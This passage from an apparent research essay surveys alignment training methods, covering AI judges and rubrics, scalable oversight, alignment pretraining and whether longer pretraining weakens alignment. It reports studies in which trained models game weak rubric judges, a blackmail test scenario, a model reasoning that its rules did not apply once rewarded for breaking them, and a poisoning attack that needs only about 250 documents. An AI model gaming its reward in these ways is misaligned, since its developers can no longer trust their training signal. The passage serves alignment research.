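Judges would do better on ordinary pairs, but the gap between the last two columns is large, at 22 to 28 points for all seven judges. Extra computing did not close it, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58 per cent with its own.

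One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected a response that did so and accepted one that assumed 3 per cent. Similarly, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written medical rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria that experts include.

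More elaborate methods produce better rubrics. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt, and calculate for each criterion

e = (strong model's pass rate) − (weak model's pass rate)

They draft five rubrics and keep the one with the highest average e. A model then writes a response that meets every criterion, and another looks for anything important that is still missing. Finally, they delete any criterion for which e is below −0.10. On several benchmarks, the finished rubrics' rankings of responses agreed with those of expert rubrics 9 per cent more than the best rival method's did. The procedure needs no preference labels, but it assumes that the stronger model gives better answers. If stronger models were also better at sounding right when they were wrong, a criterion that rewarded this would have a high e and be kept.

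Some other methods still need people. *OpenRubrics* (2025) relies on existing preference labels to filter out bad rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on agent safety, compared model-written rubrics with a version revised by people on 200 training examples. The two gave broadly similar scores, but the revised version was generally stricter because people had mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or vague.

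### Verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards need no judge, because software checks the result. DeepSeek's R1 showed that these rewards can greatly improve reasoning. People supply the problems, answers and tests.

Much of that material already exists. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot built software tasks from issues and proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its system could run more than 10,000 test environments at once. For competitive programming, it retrieved human-written tests from the pretraining data, a form of human judgement that may become more plentiful as developers collect more text. Moonshot also used questions and answers from experts, and its data team wrote complicated instructions and matching rubrics.

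Automatic checks cover only what someone has thought to test, so a program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain. A model's response can also contain a false claim that it followed an instruction, so Moonshot added a separate check for such claims.

### DeepSeek-V4 and its predecessors

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a post-training process that combines most of these methods. DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each. Rules and test cases supplied the rewards for work that was easy to check. For other work, DeepSeek-AI replaced the conventional reward model with a generative one, which generates reasoning about a response and assesses it against a rubric.

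The model being trained is also the judge. Reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judgements together, so that any gain in reasoning should make it better at both. DeepSeek-AI then combined more than ten specialists into one final model. The final model writes responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists by reducing

L = w₁D(π‖π₁) + w₂D(π‖π₂) + … + wₙD(π‖πₙ)

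where π stands for the final model's probabilities, π₁ to πₙ for those of the specialists, D for a standard measure of the difference between them (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and w for the weight of each specialist. This step needs no human labels, because the specialists provide the target for every token.

DeepSeek-AI reports superior performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but gives no count. The number is presumably far below the 23 million comparisons that Llama 2's rate would imply, though "minimal" could mean a thousand annotations or several hundred thousand. The phrase also does not specify what an annotation was or whether people wrote the rubrics.

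Moonshot describes the human part of Kimi K2's training more fully. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares pairs of its own responses using rubrics. Moonshot first trained it to do this on a mix of public and in-house preference data. Some rubrics set out the company's core values for its assistant, some are meant to prevent cheating, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. For safety training, people wrote seed prompts about subjects such as violence and fraud. One model turned these into more sophisticated attacks, and another judged whether the attacks had worked.

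During reinforcement learning, K2 also kept learning to judge from tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot hoped that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to subjective ones. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the Chatbot Arena website, based on over 3,000 user votes. This ranking is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much self-judging contributed, and users who vote quickly may favour a pleasant style.

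In 2024 Nvidia reported that models had generated over 98 per cent of the alignment data for Nemotron-4 340B. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples, roughly half of them from HelpSteer2. But Nvidia also used the HelpSteer2 examples to train the reward model that filtered the synthetic data, so they influenced much more than 2 per cent of the result.

### What a small human set adds

While building Skywork's 40 million preference pairs, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on additional comparisons that either models or people had filtered. Filtering by models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the labelling models similar pairs that people had labelled raised the score by 0.9 points compared with unaided AI labelling.

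Another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but about 290,000 pairs filtered this way were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. The experiment used judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges might need less help. It still suggests that a developer can manage with relatively few human labels if they are used to guide the AI labels.

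*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to extend existing labels to new comparisons. Under one training method, a model trained on these labels beat one trained on 50,000 original labels in a small human evaluation. Under direct preference optimisation, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, it lost to the model trained on original labels but clearly beat one trained on random labels.

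Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use no preference labels. They start from example responses and assume that these are better than anything the language model writes. Training alternates between adjusting the reward model to score the examples above the language model's own responses and training the language model to earn higher scores. With models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, this worked better than imitating the same examples. The method still requires someone to write good examples, and they compared it only with other methods that use examples alone, so the results do not show that preference labels are unnecessary.

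### Errors that judges share

An AI judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself. The risk is especially high when the same network writes and judges the answers, as at DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot, because a model that has learned something false may write it and then approve it.

*RubricBench* provides some evidence that such errors are systematic. On pairs about safety, judges with model-written rubrics chose correctly only 25 to 39 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With human rubrics, they were right 89 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding more judges makes such errors more likely. If three independent judges are each right 39 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right only 34 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked misleading pairs, which makes the scores below chance less alarming, but reinforcement learning also tends to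 find misleading responses.

AI judges can also miss preferences that nobody has taught them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects human opinions on where advertisements should appear in a chatbot's answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was the worst judge tested. After training on the human comparisons, it did significantly better than frontier models that were only given instructions.

Defenders of AI judges can reply that people share errors too. Crowdworkers rewarded web addresses that didn't work, ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, and people labeling Anthropic's early data rewarded evasive answers. Anthropic corrected that last bias with written principles and an AI judge. Developers can also use judges from several companies, which are less likely to make the same mistakes, or train the judge on tasks with known answers, as Moonshot did. These are good reasons to prefer a careful AI judge to careless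 human raters, but these methods don't correct errors that all the judges share and that no automatic check reveals.

### Exploiting the judge

Like any reward model, an AI judge makes mistakes that training can exploit, even if its error rate is low. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to mark its responses against rubrics. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the model's newly earned credits were wrong, weighting each rubric criterion by its importance. They counted a credit as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

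| Judge and subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger judge, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Stronger judge, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the medical model's responses from before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all criteria. The two measures differ slightly, but the contrast shows why testing a judge on ordinary responses can make it look safer than it is. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model was still improving at the end. Larger models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge similarly.

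Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a response that was on topic but didn't make the required point.

A better judge therefore solves most of this problem, but it can't fix an incomplete rubric. With the stronger judge, reference models preferred the trained model's responses when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without one. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

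Several methods can catch this sooner. *RubricArmor* (2026) imitates a model trying to exploit a rubric and fills the gaps it finds before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how a model learns to exploit them, and offers an automatic detector. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then checked how likely it was to write the same responses without it. When that likelihood stopped rising, real improvement had usually stopped too. In all four runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop training on a bad judge, but not to identify the missing criterion.

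### Scalable oversight

Almost all the evidence for AI judges uses human judgement as the standard. Lee and colleagues asked people which summaries were better, and Tkachenko and colleagues compared their rubrics with those of experts. Mahmoud and colleagues' three reference judges agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. None of this shows how a judge performs on work that people can't assess. If an AI judge and a doctor disagree about a case beyond the doctor's knowledge, we can't tell from the disagreement whether the judge is right.

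Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they could not check unaided. A model might point out flaws in a long report, divide it into parts that a person can verify, or argue against another model while a person decides between them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues named two conditions for relying on AI supervisors, which must keep pace with the abilities of the models they supervise and remain aligned with human goals. Longer pretraining helps with the first condition, since a more capable model can also be a more capable judge, but it does not by itself help with the second.

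The best recent evidence here comes from the Skywork project. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, and trained a reward model on each:

| What annotators had | Gain in reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 1.1 points |
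| The full procedure, with search engines, AI assistants and code checks | 3.2 points |

Annotators were not allowed to leave the final decision to a model. The gain with full assistance was eight times the gain without it. The smallest gain may be noise, because the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, but the largest is well above that. The design does not separate the contribution of AI assistants from that of search engines and running code.

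*RubricBench* suggests another useful division of labour, in which people write a few criteria and models apply them. Both results concern work that people could already judge reasonably well. A stronger test would give supervisors questions whose answers only the researchers know, along with help from a model that is sometimes wrong or misleading. If the supervisors still reached the right answers, that would be more reason to trust the method on questions nobody can answer yet.

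Automatic checks avoid the difficulty where they exist. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person has time to read, although someone must still make sure that it proves the intended theorem. No such checker exists for honesty or good advice, so developers depend on the AI judge's own values, which come partly from its pretraining and which it will pass on to every model it helps train.

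## The view that alignment should begin during pretraining

If an AI judge's values come partly from pretraining, developers could try to improve them there. Developers train a language model on trillions of tokens before they train it to behave as an assistant, and those tokens include film plots about murderous computers and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. On this view, that much text may outweigh a small dataset added at the end, so developers should include text about good conduct in the pretraining data. Language models can generate such text in bulk, so its supply could grow with the corpus without more human labels.

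### Marking text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to stop them from producing insults, personal information or badly formatted code. Software scored each sentence or line of the training text. In conditional training, the method that worked best overall, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one according to its score. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the researchers later started its output with the "good" marker.

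An ordinary model's output averaged 0.0141 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and conditional training cut this to 0.0011. Pretraining a model normally and then training it with the markers for 1.6 billion tokens was much less effective.

Despite the paper's title, no person judged the training text. A small classifier scored toxicity, and a standard program checked the code against a style guide. This made it practical to score billions of tokens, but such tools detect only what is visible in a sentence or two, so they can miss a lie made up of polite sentences.

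### The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote new training text instead of scoring existing text. For *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then used 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in midtraining, a stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. The total is about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio but far below current practice.

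They compared four models. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms, which took out 9.3 per cent of the web text, and repeated other pages to fill the gap. The remaining two had ordinary data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, roughly 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

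The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The researchers generated synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and none for the 1,503 based on textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the bad option at these rates:

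| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to questions that had no matching documents.

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with positive documents chose the bad option on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained with positive documents lost about 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

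The gap is large, but the comparison favours the positive documents in two ways. Each article question had about 2 million tokens of matching documents, so the model had read many versions of nearly every situation in the test. Also, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous information, while the questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training on those last two subjects might have brought the ordinary model well below 34 per cent.

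The format also differs greatly from real use. A model that picks the honest one of two options may still behave dishonestly partway through a long task, and Tice and colleagues could not test this because these models were too weak.

### Negative documents also helped

After post-training, the model trained with negative documents also chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary data, though more often than the one trained with positive documents. If models simply imitated the AI systems described in their training data, it should still have chosen the bad option most often, as it did before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its training data included a lot about that behaviour.

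OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a similar result in a stronger model. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the positive documents and another on the same amount of the negative ones. It then trained both copies, and a third that had been trained on neither set, to solve mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, without any safety training.

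On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on most tests the choice of set made little difference. The model trained on positive documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on negative documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where they acted as agents.

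OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document makes alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour faster in later training. This would fit the success of conditional training, where the model also saw bad text and learned to tell it apart. But the third model had no extra training, so the experiment can't show whether the subject of the documents mattered or whether another 340 million tokens on any subject would have helped as much.

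### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has had better results with a different kind of text. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents that discuss Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who follow it. Many of the stories covered ordinary difficult conversations and explained how the character reached a decision. Although none were specifically about blackmail, training on a large set of this text cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65 to 19 per cent.

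Converting the documents into questions and answers made them less effective at teaching the constitution's contents. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat containing unfamiliar claims may teach them that the assistant makes things up.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. This is the best evidence that the approach works outside small experiments, but production models also receive much other safety training, so their good behaviour can't be credited to the documents alone. After such training, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

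The two companies' results are compatible because their experiments differed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions. The documents differed too, since Anthropic's explained the values of the specific model being trained on them.

### How well the effects last

Later training on ordinary instruction data weakened the effect in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-compassion experiment:

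| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The early lead may be due more to the amount of training data than to its format. The model trained on documents was given 5.12 million tokens about compassion, and the other only 0.19 million. An AI judge scored the answers, and nobody had checked its scores against those of human experts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect may have faded because they started from a model that had already been through post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues started from scratch. But even after the ordinary training, the model trained on the compassion documents still showed more compassion towards people, whom those documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density.

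*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a similar test on a 32-billion-parameter model. Midtraining made a learned behaviour more resistant to later harmless training, but the behaviour still eroded. The result comes from a single training run.

The timing of the data may matter as much as its form. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on a specialized subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. Right after post-training, models with and without the early exposure predicted text about music almost equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had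 forgotten less about music, a benefit that testing only at the end of post-training would have missed.

The researchers then fixed the total amount of music text, so any text used in pretraining was unavailable for post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry training. Dividing the text between the two stages worked best. Models with 1 billion parameters also benefited from seeing music text in pretraining.

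Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first and never learns those below a threshold strength. If a pattern has strength s in the music text, and that text makes up a share r of the pretraining data, the pattern's effective strength in pretraining is r × s. If this is above the threshold, the network builds a separate feature for music, which later training on chemistry doesn't change. Otherwise, post-training has to alter features that the network also uses for other subjects, and the chemistry training then overwrites them.

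This is a good but indirect reason to try early exposure for alignment. The experiments measured how well models predicted responses to instructions and text about music and chemistry. They did not test the models' values or include reinforcement learning.

Later data that conflicts with the documents is a harder test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional trading world in which a model assigns crews to voyages. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter that allocates work fairly and ignores cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, chose the cheapest crew against the charter,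 the rate fell to 13 per cent. The model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation.

The model also generalised poorly to rules that its training documents described but fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another version, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained on unrelated documents. Training on documents about the charter helped, but not nearly enough to replace demonstrations. Most of these results come from one training run each, in a much simpler setting than real work.

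Rewards can override such training as well. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a 20-billion-parameter model a set of rules through documents, example responses and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking them. The earlier training slowed the shift toward breaking the rules in one of two settings but did not prevent it in either. When the model gave harmful answers, it usually reasoned that its rules did not apply. The original model, without the earlier training, reasoned this way much less often after the same rewards.

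### Share or absolute number

Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of positive documents, about 1 per cent of their training data. For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 33 trillion training tokens, 1 per cent would be 330 billion tokens, and 5.5 billion tokens would be less than 0.02 per cent. They leave open whether a fixed quantity would be enough for larger models, and other experiments give conflicting evidence.

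In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, about 250 documents were enough to teach a model a narrow behaviour, regardless of their share of the training data. This held even for a model trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest model.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and tested whether models remembered the details. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of the details, even after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. The model began to learn them when their share was above about 30 per cent.

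Their explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose that the loss on web text includes a term A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). If a unit spent on biographies lowers the loss on them by v, and they make up a share r of the data, learning them pays off only when

r × v > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

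This condition depends on model size but not on the amount of training, which is why extra training barely helped. For small shares, the threshold is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is model size. With α = 0.348, the value in the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model ten times larger could learn from a share about 22 times smaller.

The formula may also explain why 250 documents can be enough in one case while 320,000 biographies repeated thousands of times can be too few in another. The biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, each of which takes up capacity but helps predict very little text. A habit that recurs in every document has a high v because it takes up little capacity and helps predict all of them. A general lesson, such as that an AI assistant tells the truth, is probably closer to a habit, while the detailed provisions of a long constitution may be closer to the biographies.

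Overtraining could therefore matter here, though it does not matter in the same way for preference labels. If a developer trains a small model on thirty times as much web text but keeps the number of documents about good conduct the same, the share of those documents falls thirty-fold, while the threshold stays high because the model is small. The threshold is lower for large models, so the share can fall further before it is too low.

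Putting the documents near the end avoids much of this dilution. Tice and colleagues trained one variant on 500 million tokens of positive documents within the last billion tokens before post-training. The documents made up half of that final stage but 0.09 per cent of all the tokens used before post-training. After post-training, this model chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on eleven times as many such tokens throughout.

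Experiments on the amount of text added late in training mostly show diminishing returns. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a 3-billion-parameter model's bias towards synthetic systems over biological ones. The first 5.5 million tokens produced about three quarters of the change that 22 million did. Baines and colleagues tested amounts from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that larger amounts gave only slightly more protection against conflicting examples. Kutasov and colleagues, however, saw continued gains from larger sets and expect further gains.

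### What people still have to do

Even 330 billion tokens would be a modest addition for developers who already generate trillions. People could not read them all, because at the average length of Tice and colleagues' documents, they would fill about 450 million documents and take 17 million hours to read. But people could check a random sample, and the sample they need does not grow with the size of the collection. Reading 10,000 documents would take about 380 hours, and if none had a fault, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of the whole collection did. That could still leave 130,000 faulty documents, so a sample is a good way to check the general message but can easily miss rare mistakes.

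Somebody also has to decide what the documents should teach. Anthropic based its documents on a constitution that people wrote, and Tice and colleagues based theirs on a selection of writing on AI safety. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose concern for animal welfare, a value on which people disagree. Their documents presented this concern as something that successful institutions practise, without ever arguing that animals matter. A user of the finished model would have no way of knowing that it had been trained on them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call for developers to disclose such additions and to involve a wide range of people in choosing the values.

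The choice of model used to write training documents can affect the values of the model trained on them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same template, and the models trained on those documents scored 46.7, 38.4 and 37.3 per cent for compassion. Nobody had intended this effect, which is easy to overlook, and the researchers noticed it only because they had a test for compassion.

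Changing the documents' message later takes a lot of computing if they are spread throughout pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a model far smaller than today's largest. A developer who adds the documents in the final stage can revise them and repeat only that stage and post-training.

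## Does longer pretraining make a model harder to align?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the best-known argument that longer pretraining makes a model harder to align. They propose that language models have elasticity, a tendency to revert to what they learned in pretraining when trained further after alignment. They support this with a theorem and with experiments on models saved at different points in pretraining.

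### The elasticity theorem

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because software can give short codes to passages with a high probability and long codes to the rest. In an ideal code, a passage with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Apart from the unit, the average code length is the same as the loss that training reduces. Ji and colleagues therefore treat all training, including alignment, as compressing several datasets with one model of limited size.

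There are three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ is a still smaller set that someone uses to train the model afterwards. Two ratios describe their sizes:

k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is very large
l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is small

If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. In words, further training changes the fit to the alignment data about k times as much as the fit to the pretraining text, so each change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. For LIMA, which had 1.4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 750,000 tokens of fine-tuning, k is about 1.9 million.

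Ji and colleagues compare pretraining text and alignment data to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the soft one stretches further.

This looks like the missing premise in the argument for more feedback. A developer who pretrains on thirty times as much text would need thirty times as much alignment data to keep k the same. The relevant quantity would be total tokens, because in the theorem the number of parameters affects only how much detail a model can capture.

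The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions. Every token is either 0 or 1. A dataset is a branching tree of possible texts, and a larger model captures the tree to a greater depth. Within that depth, the model's probability for each text is the average of that text's frequencies in the three datasets, weighted by dataset size. These frequencies are independent across datasets and follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare.

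Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical weakness. For this question, the weighted average is a bigger problem because it ignores the order in which the model sees its data. Developers align a model after pretraining, and the data it sees last has far more influence than its share of the total. LIMA's fine-tuning examples made up about one part in two million of its training text, yet they were enough to turn it into an assistant.

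### What the theorem implies about longer pretraining

The theorem concerns the ratio between two changes, so even if its assumptions hold, it doesn't show that longer pretraining makes alignment more fragile. In the proof, the change in γ₂ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, and the change in γ₁ in proportion to 1/k². If a developer uses thirty times as much pretraining text and leaves the other two datasets alone, the fit to the pretraining text changes about 1/900 as much as before, and the fit to the alignment data about 1/30 as much. The ratio rises thirty-fold even though the fit to the alignment data changes less than it did before.

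The direction of the change is also in doubt. The paper's compression rate is compressed length divided by original length, so a lower rate is better. The paper defines γ as a constant minus that rate, so a higher γ should be better, but Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in γ as a worse fit.

A small example shows that this matters. Suppose that in each dataset half of the possible texts are half as common as average and the others are one and a half times as common, independently of the other datasets. Let the pretraining set be ten times the size of the alignment set. For each unit of l, a little unrelated text then lowers the average log-probability of the pretraining text by 0.002 and *raises* that of the alignment data by 0.020. The model's probabilities mostly follow the pretraining text, and unrelated text evens them out, which helps with anything that is rare in pretraining. For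 any independent datasets and a small enough D₃,

k × (change for D₁) + (change for D₂) = 0

so the two changes can't have the same sign. The proof gives them the same sign because it drops terms as large as the one it keeps. The inverse proportion survives, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that unrelated training will wear alignment away. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

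### Experiments on saved models

The most relevant experiment used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved at different points in pretraining. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the copies on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models still wrote something positive. They compared copies with 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and, in a separate test, copies with 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion. In both ranges, copies with more pretraining lost their positive style faster at first and then levelled off. A test of safe conversation showed the same pattern for the copies with 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

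TinyLlama's training data increases from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens, or from about 90 tokens per parameter to about 2,700. This thirty-fold increase happens to match the rise in tokens per parameter among open-weight models since 2022. Because the model's size stays the same, total tokens and tokens per parameter rise together, and the experiment can't show which of them matters.

Ji and colleagues call the fast initial drop "rebound" and interpret it as a return to the pretrained state. A simpler explanation is that a model with more pretraining learns faster from any examples. The second round of training taught the models to be negative, so a model that learns faster would drop quickly whether or not it was returning to its pretrained state. The reverse experiment fits this explanation too. When the researchers taught negative reviews first and positive ones second, they saw the same effect,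 again stronger in larger models.

Separate evidence for reversion comes from comparing the training loss when a partly fine-tuned model moves forward to a later stage with the loss when it moves back to an earlier one. Going back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions used different target texts, one of which may have been easier to predict.

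Another result conflicts with the spring analogy. Models trained on more positive reviews lost their positive style faster, and ended up less positive, than models trained on fewer. Under the analogy, a larger alignment set should act as a stiffer spring, so its effect should change less. If the result also holds for values, collecting more examples of good behaviour would improve a model at first without making the improvement last.

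There is better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on harmless tasks and compared the results with the aligned and pretrained versions. Some examples moved the models towards the pretrained version more than others. Choosing examples that required only moderate changes preserved more of the safety training, without extra safety data. This supports the idea of reversion, but Bach and colleagues call part of their evidence preliminary and did not vary the length of pretraining.

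### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested how longer pretraining affects abilities as well as new behaviour. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining performed steadily better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a copy pretrained on half as much text. The researchers call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

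In the same tests, they saw no such loss in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. The next table compares the ratios. (OLMo-1B has closer to 1.2 billion parameters on an exact count, which is why its ratios are ranges.)

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2.3 trillion | about 2,000–2,300 | none yet |
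| OLMo-1B | 3 trillion | about 2,500–3,000 | up to 3% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 3 trillion | about 430 | none seen |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 673 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2,462 | not tested |

By this measure, flagship models are closer to the larger OLMo model, and many small models are closer to OLMo-1B. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is what matters, overtraining would mainly be a problem for small models. But the two OLMo models differ in both size and ratio, and the larger one's size alone may have protected it. The 7-billion-parameter model would need 17 to 21 trillion tokens to match OLMo-1B's ratio. For mixture-of-experts models, nobody has shown whether to use active or total parameters to predict the harm.

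Total tokens can't be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Their 30-million-parameter models showed the same kind of damage within 128 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the number the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on without harm. For a 30-million-parameter model, 128 billion tokens is about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

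### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

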